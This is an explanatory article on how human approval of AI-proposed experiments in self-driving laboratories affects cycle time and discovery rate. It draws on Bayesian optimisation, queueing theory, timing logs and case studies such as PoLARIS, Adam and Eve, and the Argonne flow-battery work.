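# Human approval of AI-proposed experiments and its cost to discovery throughput

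## How the work is divided between model and scientist

In AI-guided experimentation, a computer model works out which experiments look most worth doing next. Chemists use it to raise the yield of a reaction, materials scientists to look for compounds with a wanted property, and drug researchers to decide which molecules to make and test. In some laboratories the model's choice goes straight to a robot. Many others have an approval step, meaning that a scientist must agree to the experiment before it can run, and the scientist often does the work as well. An approval step may stop a mistake or an accident, but it also takes time, and instruments produce no results while they wait for an answer.

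King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. King helped build two later systems, Adam and Eve, that chose their own experiments. Adam studied yeast genes. Its software represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Eve screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery. King regards Eve as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiments and machines carry out most or all of the work.

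### One discovery cycle, step by step

A discovery cycle is one round of designing an experiment, making the sample, testing it and analysing the result, which chemists call design-make-test-analyse. Dividing the cycle into smaller steps helps show who decides what.

A scientist can propose candidates by writing them down or by setting ranges of temperature and concentration within which every combination counts as a candidate. A language model can also draft them from the literature. Ranking puts the candidates in order of promise, and software does this when there are thousands of them. Selecting means choosing what to run next from the ranking, which may be the top entry or a lower one that a scientist prefers. Only people can approve an experiment, as defined above; software that blocks one is acting as a filter. Running an experiment covers preparation, reaction and measurement, and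 a robot, a technician or an outside laboratory can do it. The last step, interpreting, includes both feeding the measured number back to the model, which software does in a moment, and deciding what the number means.

King points out that a result that contradicts a prediction may come from a wrong hypothesis, a contaminated sample, a failed instrument or a faulty analysis. If a pump jams and the software records a yield of zero, the model will steer later experiments away from conditions that may have been good.

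Existing systems divide the work between model and scientist at different points. Co-Scientist, a system of several language-model agents, generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, reports that when Co-Scientist's developers tested its drug suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, expert scientists guided the work and decided which cell-line experiments came first. ChemAgents went further by physically carrying out six multistep synthesis-and-characterisation tasks and a seventh, photocatalytic task in a new laboratory. BioDiscoveryAgent selects genetic perturbations, and its benchmark compared those selections with existing datasets, so no new experiment was needed. The review treats proposal quality, execution and physical validation as separate responsibilities, and a good record in one is little evidence about the others.

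### Four jobs for a person

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for a scientist's part in all this, and it covers at least four jobs.

A scientist who chooses from a ranked list might get twenty candidates and pick three, so expert knowledge directly affects the result, for better or worse. A scientist who vetoes has a narrower role, striking out a candidate so that the next one moves up, which adds nothing that the model had not already proposed. Authorising an experiment means permitting it and taking responsibility for it. The person who authorises it doesn't need a view on whether it is the most informative one available, and a safety officer usually won't have one. A person can also carry out work that keeps the laboratory running without choosing any experiments. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) describes a microdroplet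 reactor that could run for up to a month if someone made fresh precursor every two days.

One can quickly tell the jobs apart by what happens if the person goes home. If the person can only veto an experiment before a fixed hour, it runs without them. If they must choose or authorise the experiment, everything waits for their decision. Everything also waits if someone must load the furnace, but a robot could do that without taking any decision away from anyone. Authorising is therefore always an approval step, choosing from a list works as one in practice, and a veto with a deadline is not one.

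The distinction between the four jobs starts to matter when a small research group buys a robot. Before that, one chemist may do all four in ten minutes, and separating them looks pedantic. The robot takes over the bench work, which removes the informal check of a chemist weighing out the reagents and noticing that something looks off. King argues similarly about credit that a laboratory's records should show whether a person replaced a reagent bottle or supplied the decisive idea, since both are human interventions.

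### Bayesian optimisation in one example

Bayesian optimisation, which King calls the most widely used approach in today's self-driving laboratories, chooses experiments by weighing their predicted results and the uncertainty of those predictions. A surrogate model, which is a statistical model fitted to the results so far, predicts the outcome of each untested experiment and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. An acquisition function then combines the two into a single score, which the software uses to rank the candidates.

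In this example with invented numbers, a chemist wants to find the temperature that gives the highest yield. Three runs gave 42% at 60 °C, 61% at 80 °C and 55% at 100 °C. The second and third columns give the surrogate's predictions for three other candidate temperatures.

| Candidate | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Upper confidence bound | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
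| 70 °C | 53% | 3 points | 59 | 0.0 |
| 90 °C | 62% | 3 points | 68 | 1.8 |
| 120 °C | 50% | 12 points | 74 | 1.2 |

The uncertainty at 120 °C is large because nobody has measured anything near it. The last two columns show two common acquisition functions. With predicted yield $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the upper confidence bound is

$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where the user sets $\kappa$, here at 2; a larger value favours the unknown. Expected improvement is the average number of points by which the new run would beat the best yield so far (61%), counting any failure to beat it as zero. It assumes that the prediction errors follow a normal distribution.

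The upper confidence bound is highest at 120 °C and expected improvement at 90 °C. Both are valid choices because the two scores weight exploration differently. A person picked the formula and the value of $\kappa$ before the first run, so "the model's choice" already reflects a good deal of human judgement.

Suppose the laboratory runs the experiment at 120 °C and gets 38%. The software refits the surrogate, which lowers the prediction near 120 °C and shrinks the uncertainty there, so 90 °C now leads on either score. This completes one cycle. A laboratory with several reactors would select a batch, a set of experiments chosen together before any results are known.

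A reviewer who looks only at predicted yield might reject the proposal to run 120 °C, because the prediction is 50%, well below the 61% already achieved. That would remove the exploration the method depends on. But a reviewer could also reject it because the catalyst decomposes at 110 °C, which the three data points don't show, and so save a wasted run. A log that records only "rejected" doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

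Finding the best condition is not always the aim. King separates Bayesian optimisation from active learning, where the point is to improve the model itself. In one drug-combination screen that he cites, covering 206 drugs and 16 cell lines, active learning gave useful predictions after about 4% of the possible experiments. Both fit a general rule for picking a design $d$ with possible outcomes $y$:

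$$d^* = \arg\max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(y \mid d)}\,[U(d,y)]$$

The rule is to choose the experiment with the highest expected usefulness $U$. Someone has to decide whether $U$ means yield, knowledge gained, or either of these minus the cost.

### Degrees of autonomy, and where approval fits

Volk and Abolhasani sort laboratories by how much people have to intervene in the cycle. Their scale describes the flow of work and data but does not directly address permission. The last column of the table below is an addition to their scale.

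| Degree | What people do | Where an approval can sit |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | Carry results to the algorithm, and its chosen settings back to the equipment | At the hand-over, where a person already holds every setting |
| Semi-closed-loop | Take some measurements by hand, or reset the equipment between runs | At those same stops |
| Closed-loop | Nothing while the loop runs | Before the start, on the objective and the limits |
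| Self-motivated | Nothing, and the system also sets its own objectives | On the objectives, if people keep that right |

In a piecewise laboratory, approval adds almost no delay because a scientist is already present. Volk and Abolhasani recommend this arrangement for expensive experiments, partly because the scientist can filter out erroneous conditions by hand, but they find it impractical for studies that need dense data, such as Bayesian optimisation over many variables. A semi-closed-loop laboratory has natural pauses, and approval during one of them need not add much delay. How long these pauses last in practice would have to be measured.

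Requiring a person to approve each experiment is incompatible with a closed loop, in which results return to the model and the next experiment starts without human involvement. A fully robotic laboratory with an "approve" button has the hardware for a closed loop but doesn't operate as one, and people who describe it by its hardware will overstate its speed. People can still give approval outside the loop, for instance by setting limits on a campaign, which is a series of experiments with one objective and one budget.

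King's own scale, from 0 to 5, deals with permission more directly. At level 2, the system may propose experiments but "requires substantial human selection, information transfer or approval". At level 3, people set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries, and the system runs within them. He adds that a highly capable system may work under close supervision for safety or legal reasons. A low level is therefore weak evidence of how good the model is. In 2024, Volk and Abolhasani knew of no self-motivated platform, the top level of their scale, and in 2026 King still describes systems whose instruments, objectives and permissible actions people have largely fixed in advance.

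### A design that keeps proposing and acting apart

Most self-driving laboratories have moved towards autonomy by automating one step at a time. By contrast, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AI safety research, proposes Scientist AI, a system that does not act at all. It is non-agentic, meaning that it is meant to explain data and answer questions without goals of its own.

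Its research cycle begins with observed data, from which the system forms a probability distribution over competing theories. It then samples experiments, with a probability that rises with the information each would give about the theories. Written out, the expected information gain of an experiment $e$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_y\,[H(T \mid y, e)],$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about which theory $T$ is true, measured as entropy, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains on average once the result $y$ is in. If two theories are equally likely and both predict a positive result, the experiment is worth 0 bits. If one gives a positive result a 90% chance and the other 10%, it is worth about half a bit.

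Nobody can list all possible experiments, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to generate them. A second network would estimate the information gain from each one. Teaching the system to choose would take no laboratory work, because the second network would learn from synthetic data, made by drawing a candidate experiment, then a theory, then an outcome as if that theory were true.

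A guardrail checks the generator's proposals before they are carried out. It estimates the probability that a proposal breaks at least one plausible reading of the safety rules, and rejects the proposal if that probability passes a threshold. It can also refer ambiguous or high-risk cases to people. Humans then "perform or simulate" the sampled experiments, the new observations are added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

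The generator chooses the experiments, the guardrail does most of the vetoing and humans carry out the work. Bengio and colleagues do not specify a sign-off for each experiment, so the fourth job, authorising, is left open. A person at the bench can decline to go on. But if robots did the bench work, the cycle as described would bring a person back only through a referral from the guardrail.

Later work has concentrated on the predictor at the centre of the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies a guardrail that blocks an answer if giving it is predicted to raise the odds of harm too far above those of withholding it. The safety argument excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which matters to a laboratory manager because a poor experiment is very often an honest mistake. LawZero,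 the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, adds in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that separate, auditable code would handle any actions, such as searches or the use of tools. On its *Research* web page, LawZero says it expects the system to contribute to scientific breakthroughs but does not say who would approve the experiments, so a laboratory that took Scientist AI as its template would have to decide that for itself.

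### What approval is for, and how to count its effect

The case for having a person approve experiments rests on validity, cost, safety and responsibility. A scientist may see that an experiment cannot answer the question, or that its settings are wrong. *The future of self-driving laboratories*, a joint analysis from academic and industrial perspectives, argues more broadly for human intuition in forming hypotheses. King says a language model's errors matter more when it controls equipment, because an incorrect command can damage an instrument, waste scarce material or create a hazard. Software also cannot accept legal liability or compensate anyone, so he wants each institution to state before deployment who may authorise each class of experiment and who can suspend the system. But he thinks requiring approval for every experiment may slow science without making it more reliable, and that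 the right amount of approval depends on the system's record, the uncertainty, and how bad and how reversible an error would be.

To judge whether an approval step is worth having, a laboratory needs to keep two quantities apart. Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. Discovery rate is the number of useful findings per unit of time. If $T$ is throughput and $p$ the share of experiments that lead to a useful finding, the discovery rate is

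$$D = T \times p.$$

Published throughput figures need some care even before $p$ is considered. Volk and Abolhasani describe a platform that could take over 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed but took closer to 100 with the longer reactions under study. They also simulated a six-variable optimisation, which performed worse as they added measurement noise, and they warn that high throughput often cannot make up for imprecise experiments. King holds that one deep explanation may be worth more than hundreds of narrow optimisations. The share $p$ is harder to determine than $T$, partly because an experiment that finds nothing can still improve the model's later choices.

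An approval step affects both the number of experiments run and the share that prove useful. For example, a hypothetical laboratory might run 100 experiments a week, of which 2% lead to a useful finding, for a total of two findings a week. If review cuts the number of experiments to 60 but raises the useful share to 4%, the laboratory makes 2.4 findings a week from 40 fewer experiments. If the share stayed at 2%, the same cut would reduce output to 1.2 findings a week.

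## Measuring where the time goes in a discovery cycle

The drop from 100 experiments a week to 60 in that example is invented. In a real laboratory, the drop depends on how long an experiment takes, how long people take to decide, and whether something else would have delayed the next run anyway. A laboratory can usually work out its own figure from records it already keeps, such as the robot's run log, the timestamps on instrument files, and the emails or software entries in which someone approved a run.

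### Timing one cycle

Seven timestamps describe a cycle: when someone starts preparing the sample, when the sample is ready, when the instrument starts, when it finishes, when the processed result reaches the model, when someone releases the next experiment, and when work on that experiment begins. The table gives invented numbers for the gaps between them in a laboratory where a technician prepares each plate of samples by hand.

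| Stage | From | To | Length | What filled the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Mon 09:00 | Mon 10:30 | 1 h 30 min | Technician preparing the plate |
| Queue | Mon 10:30 | Mon 12:00 | 1 h 30 min | Another group's samples on the instrument |
| Run | Mon 12:00 | Mon 18:00 | 6 h | Reaction and measurement |
| Analysis | Mon 18:00 | Mon 18:20 | 20 min | Data processing |
| Decision latency | Mon 18:20 | Tue 10:10 | 15 h 50 min | Model update, night, review |
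| Wait for hands | Tue 10:10 | Tue 11:00 | 50 min | Technician busy elsewhere |

The cycle took 26 hours. Execution time, which covers preparation, reaction, measurement and data processing, came to 7 hours 50 minutes. Decision latency, the time from the arrival of a result to the release of the next experiment, was about twice that. It included 5 minutes for the model to update and half an hour for the scientist to review the proposal. Nobody was there for the other 15 hours 15 minutes. If a manager asked how long approvals take, the scientist would honestly answer "half an hour", which leaves out this waiting time.

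The log needs a separate entry for the time the software takes, because that time would remain if human approval were removed. It is small here, but language models that reason at length before choosing can take much longer. Huerta, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *The convergent laboratory* that an AI agent cannot spend minutes on each decision while hundreds of experiments await scheduling.

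Some delay comes before the first of the seven times. A scientist and an engineer may need weeks to turn an idea into steps that a robot can carry out, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. Hasib, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing*, surveyed 87 papers and found that many systems produce a hypothesis but fewer go on to test one. They call the step from a hypothesis to an executable test the central bottleneck. They counted papers, not hours, so the survey doesn't show how long this step takes. The date of each proposal is still worth logging, because a log that starts with sample preparation would miss any weeks spent on this step.

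### Waiting for a decision or for a pair of hands

On Tuesday morning the next experiment needed both an approval and a technician. To separate the delay caused by approval from the delay caused by staffing, one can replay the log and work out when the experiment would have started if approval had been instant and nothing else had changed.

The model's proposal was ready at 18:25 on Monday, but the technician had gone home. She came in at 09:00 on Tuesday, found nothing approved to prepare, and did other work until 11:00. With instant approval she would have started at 09:00, and the cycle would have lasted 24 hours instead of 26, a gain of 8%. If the laboratory had instead kept the approval step and bought a robot to prepare the plates, the robot would have started when approval came at 10:10, a gain of 3%. With both changes, preparation would have started at 18:25 on Monday, and the laboratory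 would have run about 2.8 times as fast.

The savings from removing each delay can't simply be added together, because when one is removed, the other can still hold up the work. A laboratory that drops its approval step and sees little change may conclude that approval was never a problem, when the technician's working hours were setting the pace. If a robot takes over the technician's work a year later and someone brings back the approval step, the laboratory may find that approval now slows it down.

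Automated laboratories can still require a lot of manual work. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower, Naval and colleagues, 2026) describes a yeast system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that connects language-model agents to automated equipment for growing cells and measuring the small molecules inside them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, the software produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, and the researchers selected hypotheses involving five of those amino acids. Robots transferred liquids, grew the cultures and took samples, but people moved plates between workstations and refilled supplies.

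Letting the software select the hypotheses would have removed a human decision, but the plates would still have waited for someone to move them. The delay between experiments mattered because some experiments depended on earlier results. The system predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, and the prediction failed. The software suggested another compound, aminoadipate, only after the researchers fed it the new measurements, and aminoadipate did give some protection.

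Robertson, Shkroba and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the path to autonomy*, describe a harder case at Argonne National Laboratory. They wanted to find solvents in which the charged molecules of a flow battery stay stable, and contact with air spoils the samples. They tried several ways of measuring the decay, including nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). They sealed the NMR tubes with a rubber cone and melted wax, which did not suit automated preparation. The spectra were also so ambiguous that reading them took too much human supervision for autonomous work. A log should record this reading as analysis by a person, separate from approving experiments and loading machines. One of their two NMR instruments was free for long runs only at weekends, and a change in approval policy wouldn't shorten that queue.

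### The most that removing approval can save

Let $E$ be the execution time and $D$ the part of the decision latency that doesn't overlap with anything else the next experiment has to wait for. If there are no other delays, a cycle takes $E + D$ with the approval step and at best $E$ without it. The largest possible speed-up is therefore

$$S = \frac{E + D}{E}.$$

The next table applies the formula to three illustrations with invented numbers.

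| Illustration | Execution time | Decision latency | Largest speed-up | Cycles with and without the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick measurement | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 17 times | About 40 and 672 a week |
| Cell culture | 20 hours | 4 hours | 1.2 times | 7 and 8.4 a week |
| Synthesis and assay of a drug candidate | 42 days | 2 days | About 1.05 times | 8.3 and 8.7 a year |

The same four-hour wait reduces the first laboratory's output by more than nine-tenths and the second's by a sixth. In the third, a wait of two full days reduces output by less than half a cycle a year.

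The formula can also be written as $S = 1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of the cycle spent waiting for decisions. A laboratory that spends 10% of its cycle this way can raise its throughput at most 11% by removing approval.

People are most likely to make mistakes when the approval wait overlaps with other delays. Putting the full 15 hours 50 minutes from the log into the formula gives a speed-up of 3.0, but replaying the log gave 1.08. Instant approval would have saved only two hours, because the technician could not have started before 09:00. If queues and unavailable staff add a time $W$ to every cycle, the limit on the speed-up falls to $(E+W+D)/(E+W)$. If a scientist approves the next experiment while the instrument is busy with another, $D$ may fall to zero even with the approval step in place, but the scientist then decides without the latest result.

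Fixed review hours have a less obvious effect. Suppose that a scientist reviews proposals once a day at 09:00 and the next experiment starts at once. A 20-hour culture finishes at 05:00 and waits four hours, as in the table. A 25-hour culture finishes at 10:00, an hour too late, and waits until the following morning. With a review every $P$ hours, the cycle lasts

$$C = P \times \lceil E/P \rceil,$$

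where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The 25-hour culture takes 48 hours per cycle, so removing approval could nearly double its throughput. Trimming the culture to just under 24 hours would double it too, with the approval step untouched. Trimming the 20-hour culture to 16 hours would achieve nothing, because the scientist would still arrive at 09:00.

Weekends lengthen the average wait. If the scientist reviews only from Monday to Friday, the laboratory completes five 20-hour cultures a week. Four of them wait four hours each, and Friday's waits 52. The mean wait is 13.6 hours, so removing it could speed up the cycle by a factor of at most 1.68. Using the median wait of four hours would put that limit at only 1.2. A laboratory should therefore time whole weeks and use the mean. It should also check whether someone has to be there on Saturday to load the cultures, because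 if so the weekend would be idle even without the approval step.

### From six-minute experiments to eight-day ones

PoLARIS, a platform at North Carolina State University, is one of the systems that measure quickly. It makes light-emitting nanomaterials in tiny droplets that flow through a reactor, measures them automatically and adjusts the recipe. NC State's May 2026 press release, *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, reports 120 experiments in one 12-hour campaign, an average of one every six minutes. The researchers chose the starting chemicals and the objective, and the platform chose the recipes. A four-hour wait after each experiment would have extended the campaign to more than 20 days, 41 times as long.

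That is the extreme case, because it assumes one approval for every droplet. The release mentions rounds of experiments but doesn't give their size. If a round were ten experiments and someone approved each round, the campaign would have taken 60 hours, five times as long. Either way, a platform this fast could not stay close to its present pace if it had to wait for a person to make decisions at ordinary office speed.

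The Argonne work is at the other end. Robertson and colleagues at first followed the decay of their charged molecules with electron paramagnetic resonance, which detects unpaired electrons. It handled one sample at a time, and 15 mixtures took four months, or about eight days each. A four-hour wait after each mixture would have added 2% to the total time. Better mixtures took longer to test because a stable solution takes a long time to show any decay.

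Their later methods show how easy it is to enter the wrong number for $E$. Gas chromatography took 15 minutes per sample, but one test series ran for 50 days, with 500 injections. Those injections took about 125 hours of instrument time out of 1,200, and the rest was spent waiting for the chemistry to proceed. If the next decision depends on the whole series, $E$ is 50 days, and a four-hour wait makes almost no difference.

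$E$ should be the time from the release of an experiment to its result. The average gap between results is much shorter whenever samples run side by side, so using it as $E$ overstates the speed-up. The final setup had two optical plate readers, which together handled 768 samples a week. The largest plates held 384 samples, which suggests that each reader worked through one plate a week. If results arrive by the plate, a decision is needed once a week, and the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.02 for a four-hour wait. With the average gap of 13 minutes as $E$, it would give 19.

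The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) summarises an article in *Nature Catalysis* by Scheurer and Reuter, who argue that testing usually takes the most time in catalyst research, because researchers have to watch a catalyst degrade in the reactor over a long period. A robot that only speeds up synthesis would not shorten this step. They expect more from new tests designed for self-driving laboratories than from automating the existing ones. They also say that the choice of each experiment matters more when a laboratory can complete only a few cycles, and they want people to keep a controlling role within the loop. The summary gives no durations, but the argument makes sense where a test lasts weeks, because a few hours spent choosing it add little time and can prevent weeks of wasted testing.

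If those faster tests arrive, approval will take up a larger share of the cycle. For example, if a new method cuts a 30-day test to one day, a four-hour approval that used to add about half a percent to the cycle would add 17%. A laboratory should therefore repeat the timing after any large improvement in its equipment.

The 42-day drug cycle in the table is also invented, not an industry average. A medicinal chemistry team can replace it with its own figure by collecting four dates for each compound: when the team agreed the design, when synthesis began, when the purified compound was ready, and when the assay result came back. The team can also check its meeting calendar. If it picks new compounds once a week, a result that just misses the meeting waits almost seven days, and the possible speed-up rises from 1.05 to about 1.17. The team loses less if its chemists are synthesizing other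 compounds during that week.

Other parts of drug development move much faster. *Autonomous Nanomedicine*, a review of drug-carrying nanoparticles, describes one system that prepares up to 96 formulations in a working day and another, LIBRIS, that produces 1,000 to 1,200 an hour. These rates cover only making the particles, so if the team needs a biological test before it can choose the next formulation, $E$ also includes the time for that test.

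### Throughput claims and operational lifetime

The LIBRIS developers validated it on 96 formulations, which would take less than six minutes at the stated hourly rate. That rate is a theoretical throughput, or what the equipment could do at full speed. Demonstrated throughput is the rate achieved in a study, counting both preparation and measurement.

Estimates of how much approval reduces throughput depend on whether they use a platform's full speed or its demonstrated rate. On Volk and Abolhasani's droplet platform, a ten-minute stop for approval loses 200 measurements at the full speed of 1,200 an hour, but only about 17 at the demonstrated rate. Those 17 measurements may represent fewer than 17 experiments because, as Volk and Abolhasani point out, a non-destructive method can measure the same sample several times.

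Many headline numbers are capacities of this kind. Rainbow, another NC State platform, can run up to 1,000 experiments a day without human intervention, according to Nanowerk's *AI-driven robot lab speeds discovery of advanced quantum dot materials* (2025). In *Genesis*, Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) set a target of 1,000 cycles a day for a robot scientist then under development. The Genesis cycles are meant to run in parallel, so each could last many hours, and a four-hour wait might add little to any one of them. Finding someone to make 1,000 decisions a day would be harder, and waiting for that person's decision could soon take longer than the experiments.

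Speed also matters only while the equipment can keep running. Volk and Abolhasani ask developers to report both theoretical and demonstrated operational lifetimes, each with and without human assistance. Their droplet reactor, whose precursor lasts two days, has a demonstrated lifetime of up to a month with assistance and two days without. They say most reactors of this type have demonstrated lifetimes of a few hours, though many could in theory run almost indefinitely with enough starting material.

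The unassisted lifetime limits how much time a laboratory can gain overnight or at a weekend by removing the approval step. Suppose a chemist makes fresh precursor for that reactor at 17:00 on Friday and comes back at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. Without an approval step, the reactor could work for 48 of those hours, but it would be idle for the other 16 under any approval policy. A reactor that can run unattended for only six hours would gain six hours overnight.

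*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* reports that the A-Lab ran continuously for 17 days and made 36 of the 57 compounds it attempted. To use these figures in a calculation, a manager would also want to know how often people stepped in during the 17 days, and whether they did so to make a decision or to fix a problem.

### Comparisons with and without a human decision step

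The formula and the replayed log both give estimates. To measure directly how much approval reduces throughput, a team would run the same platform with and without the approval step, keeping the objective, starting data, staff hours and number of calendar days the same.

None of the comparisons for the platforms above does this. NC State compares PoLARIS's 12 hours with the years that human-led discovery can take, but the two differ in their robots, chemistry methods and decision-maker. Robertson and colleagues compare ways of measuring. Huerta and colleagues report the most striking ratio. Their search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene took five weeks, compared with 60 weeks for conventional work. But the 60 weeks is an estimate, and the faster project also had robotic synthesis and equipment that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Scientists were also closely involved,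 inspecting the model and editing it directly. The twelvefold gain is therefore evidence that a project can be fast with experts involved, but it doesn't measure how much time their involvement adds.

Such tests are hard to find, probably in part because of their cost. Volk and Abolhasani note that repeating a real campaign with a different system or algorithm is usually too expensive, and a fair test of approval would need several repeats because one lucky experiment can decide a campaign. Without a paired comparison, the size of the loss has to be inferred from timings. This is fairly safe at the extremes, where the speed-up is 17 or 1.02. It is least reliable for cycles of between a few hours and a few days, where the loss depends on who is in the building at night. A laboratory with cycles of that length could run its own test on low-risk experiments, requiring approval only in alternate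 weeks and starting each week from the same data.

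## Calculating what an approval costs or gains

A timing log measures the delay from approval in hours, but anyone deciding whether to keep an approval step needs to know how that delay affects the number of discoveries. Proposals can queue for the reviewer, so the delay may be much longer than the review itself. If the laboratory keeps working in the meantime, the model has to choose experiments without the latest results. However, a good reviewer rejects more bad proposals than good ones, which raises the share of experiments that find something.

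### The reviewer's queue

A scientist who can review ten proposals an hour would seem to have no trouble with nine. That would be true if proposals came at even intervals and each took exactly six minutes. In practice three arrive together, or one needs half an hour of reading, and the others wait. For a single reviewer, queueing theory gives

$$t = \frac{1}{c - \lambda},$$

where $t$ is the mean time from a proposal's arrival to the decision, $c$ is the number of proposals the reviewer can handle per hour and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive per hour. The table applies the formula to an illustrative reviewer with a capacity of ten an hour.

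| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | Proposals waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.8 | 98% | 5 hours | 49 |

The last column comes from Little's law. In almost any stable queue, the average number of items equals the arrival rate times the average time each item spends there.

The delay rises so steeply because a reviewer can't save up idle time, so an idle hour at two o'clock doesn't help with a rush at four. Only the spare capacity, $c - \lambda$, clears a backlog. Ten waiting proposals take about two hours to clear at five arrivals an hour, but about 50 hours at 9.8, and another backlog will usually have formed by then. Small changes near the limit therefore have large effects. Cutting the average review from 6 minutes to 5.5 would reduce the five-hour delay to 54 minutes,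 and adding a second equally fast reviewer to the same queue would reduce it to 8 minutes.

The formula assumes that proposals arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with most reviews short and a few long, and that the reviewer takes proposals in order and is always on duty. The five hours are therefore working hours, and if the reviewer works an eight-hour day, the wait often runs into the next day.

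A more general formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to AI output that waits for human checking, allows any spread of review times. The mean wait before the review begins is

$$t_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+v^2}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{c},$$

where $\rho = \lambda/c$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and $v$ is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. With nine arrivals an hour and a capacity of ten, the wait is 27 minutes if all reviews take equally long, 54 minutes in the exponential case ($v = 1$) and 2 hours 15 minutes if $v = 2$. A laboratory where most approvals take a minute but an occasional one takes an hour will have longer queues than its average review time suggests.

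Bartolucci and Vivo use the formula to show that a process can shorten the average task and still make tasks wait longer. In their simulation, doing a task by hand takes about an hour. With AI help, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that slips through and comes back as extra work, which brings the average to 51 minutes. Tasks still wait longer with AI help unless more than about 0.76 arrive per hour, because the few that come back delay everything queued behind them. The model describes office work in general, but the same calculation suits a laboratory. If an approved experiment fails and comes back to the scientist, the time spent dealing with it should be counted as review time.

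*La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on language-model agents for self-driving laboratories, cites a catalysis campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments. That is 13 minutes per experiment, so one person could review about 4.6 an hour. The reasoning presumably covered more than approval, so approval alone could be quicker. PoLARIS, the droplet platform at NC State, averaged ten experiments an hour, so a reviewer who spent 13 minutes on each would fall further behind every hour.

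In many laboratories the queue can't grow without limit, because a reactor that is waiting for approval produces no result and so prompts no new proposal. The backlog consists of idle reactors. Suppose a laboratory has ten reactors, its experiments last an hour on average, and its one reviewer needs six minutes on average for each proposal. A queueing calculation for a fixed number of reactors gives 7.9 experiments an hour, compared with 10 if approval were instant. If 2% of experiments lead to a useful finding, the laboratory makes about 16 findings in 100 hours instead of 20. With twenty reactors it would run 10 experiments an hour out of a possible 20, so buying ten more reactors would add only about two experiments an hour.

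*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have severe consequences, caps how much enters human review so that the work never exceeds the reviewers' hours. A cap may reduce a laboratory's discovery throughput only slightly, because the model re-ranks its candidates after every result, and a proposal queued for five hours may no longer be ranked first.

### Choosing before the results are in

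A laboratory can keep working while a proposal awaits approval if it has other approved experiments to run, but the software will have chosen those experiments without the results that are still outstanding. By Little's law, if a platform runs ten experiments an hour and approval takes four hours, about 40 experiments are awaiting approval at any time. The software therefore chooses each new experiment without the results of at least 40 earlier ones, which is a third of the results in a 120-experiment campaign. A laboratory that grows one 20-hour culture at a time needs only one spare approved culture to cover a four-hour wait.

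Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, calculated what an optimiser loses when it must choose experiments before earlier results arrive. They treat batches and delays as one problem, in which the latest result available for each choice is up to $B$ rounds old. With batches of ten, the optimiser makes its first ten choices with no results and its next ten with only the results of the first ten. With a fixed delay of ten, it makes every choice using only results from at least ten rounds earlier. They measure the loss as regret, which is the gap between the best possible outcome and the expected outcome of the chosen experiment, added up over all the choices.

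If the software simply kept using its old ranking until new results came in, it would pick the same experiment again and again. Their algorithm, GP-BUCB, avoids this by using a property of Gaussian processes, the most common kind of surrogate model. The uncertainty that a Gaussian process assigns to a candidate depends on where someone has measured but not on what they found. The software can therefore reduce the uncertainty around an experiment that is still running, and score the candidates as

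$$a(x) = \mu_{\text{done}}(x) + \kappa\,\sigma_{\text{done + pending}}(x).$$

The prediction $\mu$ uses finished experiments only, while the uncertainty $\sigma$ treats pending ones as if they were finished.

In the earlier yield example, the run at 120 °C had the highest upper confidence bound, 74, because its uncertainty was 12 points. Once that run is under way, the software might cut that uncertainty to 3 points, which would lower the score to 56 and leave 90 °C in the lead with 68. The result at 120 °C was 38%, after which 90 °C would have been the next choice anyway, so choosing it before the result came in would have lost nothing. If the result had been 75%, the run at 90 °C would probably have been wasted.

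Counting pending experiments as finished makes the software overconfident, since it doesn't have their results yet. Desautels and colleagues correct for this by making $\kappa$ larger. Their guaranteed limit on regret is then $e^C$ times the limit for an optimiser that receives every result before choosing again, where $C$ is the most information the pending experiments could still provide about the unknown function. The limit rises by about 11% if $C = 0.1$ and nearly triples if $C = 1$. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual losses are often smaller.

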